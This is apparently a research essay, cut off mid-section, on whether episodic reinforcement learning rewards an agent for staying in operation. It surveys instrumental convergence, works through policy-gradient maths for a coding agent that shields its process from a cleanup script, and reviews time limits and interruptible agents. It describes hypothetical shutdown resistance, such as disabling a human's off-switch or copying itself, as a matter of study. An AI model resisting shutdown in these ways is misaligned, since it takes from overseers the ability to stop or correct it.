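# Why self-continuity rarely pays off in episodic reinforcement learning

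## What self-continuity is and why training was expected to reward it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that the behaviour that led to high scores becomes more frequent. Developers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it for language models that work through long tasks with software tools. A program that acts in this way is called an agent, and self-continuity means an agent staying in operation. Few developers ask for self-continuity, but almost every task seems to need it, since an agent that has stopped can do nothing more towards any goal. Some writers on AI safety have concluded that a capable agent will avoid shutdown (a stop caused by something other than its own completion of the task) as a means to its other ends. A further conclusion, which fewer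 of them argue in full, is that training will reward staying in operation so regularly that agents come to value it for its own sake. Whether training does so depends on how reinforcement learning assigns rewards.

### A coding agent at work

Some agents are trained to repair faults in software. *SWE-World* (2026) defines such a task by a repository (the folder holding a project's code), a base commit (the exact version of the code at which work begins), a problem statement (such as a user's bug report), and a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). The agent is a language model connected to a command line. It reads the report, then repeatedly issues a command and reads the output until it submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 15 to 50 actions as typical for one reported issue.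 The tests are run only after the patch is submitted. The reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a partial repair that fails any required test earns the same reward as doing nothing.

Each attempt takes place in isolation. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) reports that training pipelines typically give every task its own container, a sealed-off file system with the code and tools inside. The next attempt starts from the base commit, with the bug back in place and the last attempt's files gone. Developers usually run a group of attempts at the same issue (8 to 16, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*), and the algorithm makes the actions from the better-scoring attempts more probable. This update requires only the record of what each agent saw and did.

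The standard terms of the field fit this example closely. A policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability, given what the agent has observed so far. In a language-model agent the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the policy. A reward is the number that the scoring rule issues after an action, and an episode is one bounded attempt at a task, whose rewards count only towards actions taken within it. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it in its episode. For an action at step *t* of an episode that ends at step *T*:

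G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The coding agent receives no reward until the tests run, so every reward in the sum except the last is zero. Without discounting (γ = 1), each of its 15 to 50 actions has the same return, either 1 or 0. The sum's upper limit matters for self-continuity because nothing an agent could do after step *T* adds to the return of its earlier actions.

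### Means and ends

The expectation that training rewards self-continuity rests on a distinction between instrumental and intrinsic goals. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else, and an intrinsic goal for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the distinction with an AI assistant that observes Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. The assistant cannot tell from that choice alone whether Alice eats vegetables for their own sake or as a means to good health. Many authors call intrinsic goals "terminal" or "final". "Intrinsic", the word used in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), avoids confusion with terminal states, which end an episode in reinforcement learning.

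Applying the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental goals to a machine requires a test that an observer could carry out. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) define a policy as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They add that, on a strict reading of "consistently", the policy must pursue the goal even when doing so serves no further purpose, and only intrinsic goals would qualify. An observer could therefore check whether an agent keeps pursuing something after it stops being useful for anything else. If Alice learned that vegetables did nothing for her health, whether she kept eating them would be evidence of whether she valued eating them for its own sake.

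### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea that artificial agents would protect their own operation goes back at least to Omohundro (2008), which opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, such a robot will resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources even when this harms other people, all without being programmed to fear death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later simplified the argument. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should keep itself on.

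Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name and form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is first on his list. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by surviving, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no intrinsic value on survival. Omohundro had used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests a felt urge. He observed that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

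The best-known illustration is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which *The shutdown problem* quotes from his 2019 book. *The Off-Switch Game* explains that even a robot wholly indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. Russell has also put the example as a small decision problem, in a public exchange with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Tony Zador that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables the human. Suppose that fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, that the human switches the robot off with probability *p*, and that pressing the button carries no penalty. The expected reward is then 1 − *p* if the robot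 leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the optimal policy is to press the button for any *p* above 0.

Zador objected that attacking people is a risky way to protect a coffee delivery. In the example, this amounts to adding a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so the robot should press it only if *p* is greater than *c*. Russell correctly answered that he had described the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it. But his example involves no training, and an agent in training may not find that solution, because it improves only on behaviour that turns up in its own attempts.

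LeCun replied differently, arguing that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. Ngo and colleagues worry far more about such agents than LeCun does, but they agree with him on this point. They remark that survival in the coffee example would only be useful for as long as the errand takes. They are concerned about broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or across many kinds of situation, and which would give an agent reasons to survive on a matching scale. Likewise, if the coding agent's only goal is to pass the tests, it has an instrumental reason to keep running only until it has submitted a patch that will pass.

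Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known formal version of the thesis in 2021. They define the "power" of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and prove that, in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states with high power. Ngo and colleagues report that later work extended this result to some suboptimal policies. These theorems compare policies across many possible goals and don't establish what a particular set of training tasks rewards.

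Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's formulation. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad disputes the inference from the first to the second. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. His main target is the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, but the same gap exists for modest claims. It is very hard to deny that staying in operation is useful for nearly any task, but whether agents will make an effort to stay in operation depends on what else they value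 and what they would have to give up.

Omohundro and Bostrom both start from an agent that already has a goal and reasons competently about how to reach it. Self-continuity can be useful to such an agent even if no training update ever rewarded pursuing it. Showing that an agent would learn to pursue it as an intrinsic goal takes a separate argument.

### From repeated reward to an intrinsic goal

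*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the word "intrinsification" for the process by which a means becomes an end, and draws a parallel between human learning and reinforcement learning: both repeat what has led to reward. The authors count this among the most speculative parts of their paper. Spelled out for a means *M*, the argument has these steps:

1. Developers train an agent on many different tasks and reward it for completing them.
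2. *M* helps to complete a large share of those tasks.
3. In those tasks the agent therefore earns reward by pursuing *M*, and training reinforces the pursuit of *M* again and again.
4. A policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes together with reward.
5. The policy may therefore learn *M* as a goal in its own right, and pursue it where it helps with nothing.

Step 4 is the main heuristic that Ngo and colleagues use to predict what goals advanced systems will learn. They qualify it with "all else equal" and note that a goal need not correlate perfectly with reward, since a policy could learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the cases where it brought no reward. They see several ways an unwanted goal could correlate with reward. Human raters may consistently reward the wrong thing, such as a convincing falsehood. A policy may learn to aim at the feedback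 mechanism itself, for example the number that a supervisor records. Or a feature of the training tasks may happen to accompany success. For example, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them as an end in itself.

A small experiment illustrates step 5. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment, from work by Langosco and others in 2022, in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. There were more boxes than keys during training. In testing, the researchers provided more keys than boxes, and the agent kept competently collecting keys even though most of them no longer opened anything. This could happen because every key is worth picking up while keys are scarce, so training rewards an agent that seeks keys just as much as one that seeks only as many keys as it has boxes. The agent could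 also either pick up a key or not, and its reward depended on which it did.

Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced systems. He argues that training on a broader range of situations leaves less room for such errors, and that many of the known examples come from very simple agents. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. That last point seems weak, because what a model says about a strategy need not match how it acts after thousands of updates on tasks with a scoring rule. Ngo and colleagues had anticipated this general line of reply. They argue that an optimisation algorithm selects whatever goals produce low training loss, with some preference for simple ones, and that understanding what the developers meant does not by itself make a policy adopt it. Thorstad's point about breadth is stronger. A means that helps in one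 task but is useless or harmful in the next would not correlate very consistently with reward, so a varied set of tasks is a harder test of step 2.

Alignment researchers also make a version of this argument in which the means is power. Developers set up agents to finish tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some control over money, computing capacity or other people's decisions, so training may strengthen a tendency to gain control regardless of what it is for. The imagined symptoms are mostly mundane, such as an agent reserving more computing capacity than its experiment needs. One objection is that calling the tendency intrinsic adds nothing, because a prudent agent would do the same for ordinary instrumental reasons, much as people buy insurance. This objection is hard to answer from a single case, because an agent with either motive would reserve the extra capacity. But when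 the extra capacity plainly cannot help, as surplus keys cannot, only an agent with the intrinsic goal keeps reserving it.

The difference can matter a great deal in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies a related mistake, in which a system that learns a reward function from human choices scores a person's instrumental goals as if they were intrinsic. The paper uses a simple example to show that, in certain environments, an agent acting on such a reward function produces highly undesirable outcomes. That mistake comes from learning what a human wants, not from repeated reinforcement of an agent's own behaviour, so the example is better evidence that step 5 would be serious than that it is likely.

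None of these versions has self-continuity as its *M*. Ngo and colleagues give acquiring resources as their example of a goal that training might reinforce, and the other common version uses power. Their paper does mention survival, in the coffee example and in a list of power-seeking behaviours that includes avoiding shutdown, but only as a means for an agent to achieve some other goal. Resources appear both as a goal that training might reinforce and as a means, and the two roles are easy to confuse. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues write that this overlap is no coincidence, because goals that contribute to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful in deployment for much the same reasons. Extending the argument to self-continuity would require the reverse inference, that what is useful to an agent will be rewarded in training, and the endnote does not claim this.

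### What continues

"Remaining in operation" is also ambiguous. It can refer to at least five things, which would mostly stop together for a person but don't have to for a software agent.

| What continues | In the case of the coding agent | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The current run | The process now working on the bug | A stop before it has submitted a patch |
| The instance after the episode | The same process, still active once the tests have run | The ordinary close of the attempt |
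| Its memory | Notes and files that a later attempt could read | A fresh container without them |
| Its weights | The stored numbers that determine the policy | Deletion or, in a stricter sense, further training that alters them |
| The deployed model | The version that a developer offers to users | Withdrawal or replacement |

A developer can stop one run while thousands of others continue on the same weights. A company can withdraw a model from service and keep its weights in storage. Training preserves the weight file but changes the values in it at every update, so "the weights continue" could mean either that the file still exists or that its values are unchanged. Ngo and colleagues list the preservation of existing goals as an instrumental goal, and their concern is with changes to the values in the weights, which can occur while every process keeps running.

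The literature on shutdown tends to conflate different kinds of self-continuity. *The shutdown problem* counts an agent that copies itself to new servers as one that resists shutdown. Copying preserves the weights, and perhaps the memory, but not the process on the original machine. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that agents that can easily duplicate themselves need not care about any particular implementation, and that for them the continuity of goals may be a key part of what survival means. Similarly, Ngo and colleagues argue that an instance that runs only for a limited time might still plan beyond that time by launching new instances of the same policy that share its long-term goal. Such an agent could have a very long-range goal and no use for its own continuation past the end of the episode.

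The connection to reward differs in each case. Continuing the current run is clearly connected to reward, because a coding agent that stops before submitting a patch will not pass the tests. Survival of the instance after the episode adds nothing to the return defined above, which ends at step *T*. Memory could affect later rewards only if something carries it into a later episode. The weights and the deployed model outlast any single episode, and whether an action in one episode can earn reward by protecting them depends on how developers connect that episode to others. The five cases therefore need separate evidence, and evidence that an agent kept its current run going is not evidence that it values the survival of its weights.

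Most of the argument from repeated reward holds when *M* is self-continuity. Developers do train agents on many tasks, and the box-and-key agent shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. The premise in steps 2 and 3 still has to be established, namely that across a wide range of training tasks, agents earn reward by keeping themselves in operation, in at least one of the five senses, regularly enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

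## When a training update reinforces staying on

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy gradient methods, which make an action more probable if its return was better than average for the situation and less probable if it was worse. The gap between an action's return and that average is its advantage. If an agent takes an action in every attempt, as is often the case with staying on, the action can have an advantage of zero even when the task requires it.

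### The expected push on one action

Suppose that at some point in an episode the coding agent can either protect its current run or carry on with the repair. Protecting the run might mean moving its process out of reach of a cleanup script that stops long-running jobs. The network produces a number for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Call the probability of protecting *q*, the expected return after protecting R₁, and the expected return after carrying on R₀. The average return in this situation is then:

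V = q·R₁ + (1 − q)·R₀

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out how a single sampled action changes the logits. If the agent takes an action that had probability P and advantage A, the logit of that action moves by (1 − P)·A. The logit of every other action moves by minus its own probability times A. (A learning rate multiplies all of these and is left out here.) The logit of protecting can therefore move in two ways:

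- With probability *q* the agent protects its run. The advantage is R₁ − V, which equals (1 − q)·(R₁ − R₀), so the logit of protecting moves by (1 − q)²·(R₁ − R₀).
- With probability 1 − *q* the agent carries on. The advantage is R₀ − V, which equals −q·(R₁ − R₀), so the logit of protecting moves by q²·(R₁ − R₀).

Weighting each movement by its probability gives the expected push:

q·(1 − q)²·(R₁ − R₀) + (1 − q)·q²·(R₁ − R₀) = q(1 − q)·(R₁ − R₀)

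*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula that leads to the same result. The gradient on a logit is the action's probability times its advantage, here *q* times (1 − q)·(R₁ − R₀). In tasks with many situations, this is also multiplied by how often the policy reaches the situation, so a choice that never comes up in training has zero gradient.

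The sign of the expected update depends only on whether protecting the run earns a higher return than carrying on. Its size also depends on q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the agent protects its run half the time, about 0.01 when it does so once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it always or never does. Mei and colleagues show how much this can slow learning with an example in which the best of three actions earns 5 and the other two earn 4. If the policy picks the best action with probability 0.002, its expected reward is almost 1 below the best possible, but the whole gradient is smaller than 0.003.

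The proofs cover the simplest setting, in which each situation has its own logits. In a language model, all situations share the same weights, so an update in one can change behaviour in another. The formula covers only the direct effect of reward, and a model could still learn to protect its runs by generalizing from other goals.

### Three requirements and an example

The difference R₁ − R₀ has parts of its own. Let *c* be the expected reward that the agent gives up by protecting its run, for instance because the protective commands use up working time. Let *p* be the probability of an ending that protection would avert, and *W* the expected reward from the rest of the task. An agent that protects its run can expect W − c, and one that carries on can expect (1 − p)·W. The expected push is therefore:

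q(1 − q)·(p·W − c)

For this to be positive, training has to meet three requirements:

- Rollouts differ in whether the agent protects its operation. Otherwise q(1 − q) is zero.
- Protection changes when the episode ends. Otherwise *p* is zero.
- The time gained earns reward. Otherwise *W* is zero.

p·W also has to exceed the reward the agent gives up to protect its run. Suppose the agent gives up 0.01, and the rest of the task is worth 0.6 because an uninterrupted agent passes the tests 60% of the time. The table shows the result for four versions of the coding task when the agent protects its run in one attempt out of ten.

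| Version of the task | *p* | *W* | R₁ − R₀ | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit ends every run at the same point | 0 | 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.0009 |
| The script stops 1 run in 100 | 0.01 | 0.6 | −0.004 | −0.00036 |
| The script stops 1 run in 20 | 0.05 | 0.6 | +0.02 | +0.0018 |
| The script stops 1 run in 20, but only after the tests have run | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.0009 |

When the ending is fixed, protection wastes a little time and training discourages it. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of interruption is one in twenty. The exact advantage of protecting is (1 − *q*) times the difference in the fourth column, but the two are almost equal when the action is rare. Protection breaks even at *p* = *c*/*W*, which here is a one-in-sixty chance of interruption. Zador's amendment to Russell's coffee example led to the same kind of threshold.

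An advantage of 0.02 is small compared with the noise, because each run scores only 0 or 1. In this example, protected runs pass 59% of the time and unprotected runs 57%. If the agent protects one run in a hundred, it takes about 60,000 attempts before the gap is as large as its own standard error. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that trains a language model in mathematics by sampling 16 responses to each of 512 problems per round, so it would make 60,000 attempts in seven or eight rounds. Coding attempts are slower and more expensive, but a large training run could still reinforce protection with an advantage this small.

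### Being on as a precondition of reward

The most serious objection to this account is that agents earn reward only while they are on. Keys, money and information accompany reward in some tasks, but being on accompanies it in all of them. The correlation looks perfect, so self-continuity should be the most likely intrinsic goal under Ngo and colleagues' heuristic about consistent correlation with reward.

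An agent stays on during its failures as well as its successes. Suppose it attempts the same bug eight times, running each time until it submits a patch, and three of the patches pass. Knowing that an attempt stayed on until the end doesn't help predict whether it passed. The three successes differ from the five failures in what the agent did, such as whether it opened the right file, and those are the actions the update makes more or less probable.

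If protecting the run counts as 1 and carrying on as 0, the formula q(1 − q)·(R₁ − R₀) is the covariance between protecting and the return, a measure of how far the two vary together. Anything that is the same in every rollout has zero covariance with the return, however much the return varies. Its correlation with reward is undefined, not perfect, because computing a correlation means dividing by how much each quantity varies, which here is zero for one of them. Animals differ from the coding agent here. They fear predators because their ancestors differed in how well they escaped, and those differences affected how many offspring they left.

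This reply doesn't depend on subtracting an average. Some simple algorithms multiply each update by the raw reward, which pushes up every action in a successful attempt. But Li shows that the changes to the logits always sum to zero, so one action's logit can rise only if others fall. Once an action has a probability of 1, the factor 1 − P is zero, so even a large reward doesn't change its logit.

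The objection still has some force early in training, when agents vary in how long they keep going. A coding agent may give up after three commands without submitting a patch and score 0. Training then makes continuing more likely at the points where the agent used to give up, and all three requirements hold. Training does reward continuing the current run here, but the effect weakens as early stopping becomes rare. It also strengthens the specific action of issuing another command instead of giving up. An agent can learn that action as part of finishing a repair or through a representation of its own operation, and the update doesn't determine which.

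### Comparing attempts within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, builds the comparison between attempts into the algorithm. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the average return with a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward instead. For attempt *i* with reward r(i), the advantage is:

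A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the attempt (roughly, every word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage. In the group of eight with three passes, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing attempt about −0.77. If all eight attempts open with the same command, that command gets an advantage of +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, which sum to zero. The cancellation is exact if all tokens count equally, as they do in *DAPO*. The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a shared command counts for more in a short attempt than in a long one.

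If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that a group with equal scores contributes nothing, no matter how many of its attempts were wrong. In the *DAPO* experiments, the share of problems the model always solved kept growing, so DAPO discards groups with equal scores and samples more until the batch is full.

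Suppose that a server failure stops all eight attempts before any of them has submitted a patch. All eight then get the same score, 0, so the algorithm makes no change to whatever the agent did beforehand. An interruption gives the agent a reason to guard against interruptions only if some attempt in the group escaped it.

Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, it also credits actions that made no difference. If one of the eight attempts protected its run for no good reason and happened to pass, the protective commands get an advantage of +1.29. Over many groups the luck should even out, leaving an expected push of zero, but the policy can still change. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) studied models trained with coin-toss rewards unrelated to their answers. The expected advantage of every answer was zero, yet the models became more deterministic.

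They trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a probability from its old value. In *DAPO*'s example, which uses the usual limit of 20%, an action with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while an action with probability 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Some researchers have argued that clipping therefore amplifies whatever a model was already likely to do, but others dispute this. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, even though it narrows the range of a model's outputs. If this narrowing also occurs in agents, one that already protects most of its runs could come to protect nearly all of them without being rewarded for it. This is a conjecture, because the experiments mainly used mathematics problems.

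### Reward from later episodes

The return includes only rewards from the action's own episode, a rule called per-episode credit. Suppose that during one attempt the coding agent leaves a helper process running, which lowers that attempt's expected reward by 0.01 but raises the chance of success at the next task from 0.6 to 0.9. The algorithm updates the first attempt's actions using only that attempt's reward, so leaving the process running has an expected effect of −0.01. The gain of 0.3 comes in the second episode and can be credited only to actions taken there. Under GRPO, even those actions may get no extra credit, because if the process helps every attempt in the second group equally, the group's average rises by as much as each attempt's expected score.

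Scoring the intermediate steps of a task doesn't change this. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that rewards each step of a solution and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it. The sum includes no rewards from beyond the end of that solution.

Of the five kinds of self-continuity, only continuing the current run can meet all three requirements within one episode. For the other four, *W* is zero and pursuing them has only a downside, unless developers assign credit jointly across several linked episodes.

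### Why a lack of reward is not a penalty

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) argues that developers should build AI systems that place no value on their own continuation, and recommends episodic reward as one way to do so. Mao argues that a system that gets no reward for being present in future episodes lacks the main mechanism by which reinforcement learning produces a preference for self-preservation.

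The derivation above supports this for future episodes but not for the current run, because in the example with one interruption in twenty the agent earns its +0.02 within a single episode. Mao doesn't test this with a reinforcement learning experiment. The paper's training experiments fine-tuned a small language model on 500 synthetic passages and measured changes in how it described itself, so they provide little evidence about how reward affects behaviour. Mao also accepts that a capable system might work out for itself that staying on serves its goals, and proposes a separate constraint on its planning to prevent this.

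Under a policy gradient, a preference that a model has before reinforcement learning begins doesn't fade just because nothing reinforces it. If protecting the run and carrying on lead to the same return, the expected push is zero for every value of *q*. A model that protects its run in 30% of attempts at the start of training would, on average, get no push away from 30%. This weakens Mao's argument that a hidden preference for self-continuation could not persist under the full set of proposals, because the argument relies partly on the lack of reinforcement.

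A small loss of reward does discourage protection, but slowly. In the version of the task with a fixed ending, protection reduces reward by 0.01 and achieves nothing. With exact gradients and the step size of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues use in their proofs, it takes about 670 updates to bring the rate of protection down from 30% to 15%, about 4,500 to reach 3%, and about 43,000 to reach 0.3%. Real training uses different step sizes, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern, which is that each update reduces protection by less as protection becomes rarer. A disposition that appears only when someone threatens to shut the agent down doesn't reduce reward during training if no episode contains such a threat.

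Experiments on forgetting give some indirect support to the idea that unrewarded traits survive. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail reward, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. Each method was used to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. As performance on the new task improved, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly the same under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends towards a policy close to the original among the many that would solve the task.

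They also built a small image-recognition task in which several answers were equally correct. For a picture of an even digit, the network could name any even digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep giving the ones it already tended to give. Supervised training pushed it towards one arbitrary choice of labels, and the network lost more of an earlier skill. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning and attributed the difference to training on the model's own outputs. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills, and a tendency to resist shutdown might not persist in the same way.

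Some training methods actively preserve a model's starting behaviour. Many versions of GRPO penalise the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, the update consists only of this penalty. It pulls the policy back towards the reference model, so if that model tended to protect its runs, the penalty helps preserve that tendency.

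To train this tendency away, developers need to score the agent lower when it protects itself. Mao proposes an equivalent approach, giving extra reward for facilitating shutdown and supporting a successor system. If the coding agent earned a 0.05 bonus for leaving the cleanup script alone, R₁ − R₀ in the case of one interruption in twenty would fall from +0.02 to −0.03, and training would discourage protection. The bonus could have this effect only in episodes where the script is present and the agent sometimes interferes with it.

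## How the end of an episode is scored

In the example with the cleanup script, protecting the run increased the reward partly because a stopped run scored 0, the same as a failed repair. Developers can instead credit a stopped run with an estimate of the reward it would have received, subtract a penalty for its length, or leave it out of the update. This choice can reverse the sign of the update, so whether training penalizes agents for being stopped depends on how developers handle stopped runs.

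### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium, a software library that connects training algorithms to simulated tasks through a standard interface, reports two kinds of ending separately (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, such as success, failure or death in a game. It is truncated when something outside the task stops it, usually because the agent has run out of steps but could have kept going. For example, a coding agent terminates the episode by submitting a patch, but if it runs out of commands first, the episode is truncated.

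The difference matters to algorithms that use a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. After each action, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate for the previous state towards a learning target. The target combines the reward *r* that followed the action with the critic's own estimate V(s′) for the next state. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give these targets for tasks with no natural time limit:

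- Termination: y = r
- Truncation with bootstrapping: y = r + γ·V(s′)

The second formula also applies to every step before the last one in an episode. The first leaves out V(s′) because nothing can follow a terminal state. Pardo and colleagues say that using the first formula for truncation is a common mistake in such tasks.

Suppose the last reward is 0, γ is 1, and the critic estimates that the rest of the task is worth 0.6. The target is then 0.6 if the ending counts as a truncation and 0 if it counts as a termination. Whenever the agent can expect positive reward, the critic will rate states in which the run is still going above states in which it has ended. (If every further step costs reward, the order is reversed.)

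This leads the agent to avoid the end of the episode only if some action can prevent or delay it, though it can look like a built-in preference for staying on. If the run has a 10% chance of ending regardless of what the agent does, every action loses the same share of the future reward.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the two formulas with a car race of a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent can cross the line on a course that would lead to a crash, because the crash will never happen. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as if the race would continue, so it earns less reward by the finish but drives more safely towards the end. The agent can't make the race longer in either version.

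For an episode cut off after step *T*, bootstrapping adds one term to the return of an action at step *t*:

γ^(T−t+1)·V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the episode was cut off. The term estimates how the same run would have continued and includes nothing from the next episode. The software has to keep the two episodes separate. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library that computes returns and advantages from long records in which one episode follows another. After a truncated step, the next stored value belongs to a new episode, so the user has to supply the correct continuation value separately. Credit is therefore still assigned within each episode, although the return now includes a forecast.

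### What agents learn from a fixed time limit

Pardo and colleagues use the two-state Last Moment problem to show what an agent can gain from knowing when its episode will end. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after *T* steps, so the best policy is to stay in A for *T* − 1 steps and jump on the last one, before the penalties begin. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this policy, so the best it can do is stay in A.

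Bootstrapping at the limit would remove the benefit of the late jump. With a discount factor of 0.99, being stuck in B forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the target for jumping on the last step would be 1 + 0.99·(−100) = −98, compared with 0 for staying.

The same thing happens in Hopper, a more realistic task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward. The episode terminates early if the robot's body drops too low. Pardo and colleagues trained one agent with the remaining time as an extra input and treated the time limit as a termination. Just before the limit, the agent threw itself forward to gain distance and fell, which they call a "photo finish". The fall would have ended the run if the simulation had continued. The agent received the remaining time as input but could not postpone the end, so it learned to gain as much distance as it could before the limit.

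They then trained a Hopper agent with bootstrapping at the time limit. Its training episodes lasted 200 steps according to the paper's introduction and 300 according to the section on the experiment, either of which is only about two seconds of simulated time. In testing, the agent hopped for a million steps, or about two hours, the longest the test allowed. It did much better than agents trained with the standard treatment of time limits, including one with training episodes of 1,000 steps.

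A small grid task shows more directly what bootstrapping rewards. Reaching one corner earns 50, reaching the opposite corner earns 20, and each move loses 1. The episode ends after three steps or on reaching a goal. The agent that was given the remaining time went to the closest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent trained with bootstrapping always headed for the corner worth 50, even when it was more than three steps away. In those episodes it earned only penalties, but it ended in a cell from which it could collect more reward if the episode continued.

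Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, used a different training algorithm and simulator and also found that bootstrapping at time limits helped. The gains were largest for two simulated animals that often reached the limit without falling over.

These results qualify the earlier conclusion that survival past the end of an episode adds nothing to an action's return. Survival itself still adds nothing, but bootstrapping rewards an agent for ending the episode in a state from which it could continue well, even though it can't change the time limit. The hopping agent learned to be upright at the cut-off because the critic assigned a higher value to an upright robot than to a falling one.

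Bootstrapping also removes the reward for resisting the cut-off. Suppose the hopping agent could press a button that delayed the reset. If the critic is accurate, V(s′) already equals the reward the agent would collect on average by carrying on, so the delay gains it nothing and any penalty for pressing the button is a net loss. If the limit counted as a termination, pressing the button would save γ·V(s′). An agent would also gain by delaying a cut-off whenever the critic underestimated the rest of the run.

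### Interruptions that an agent could prevent

A time limit usually comes at the same point whatever the agent does, but a person might intervene only in certain situations, which the agent can learn to avoid. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns 0. Carrying a box is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns from the interventions to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

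"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's actions instead of changing the task, so that in the training data the agent appears to have chosen to stop. It also proposes that the learning algorithm should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. The paper calls an agent with this property safely interruptible, meaning that it learns neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions.

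Whether an algorithm has the property depends on how it values the next state. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. Their targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ·(the highest Q-value of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ·(the Q-value of the action actually taken in the next state)

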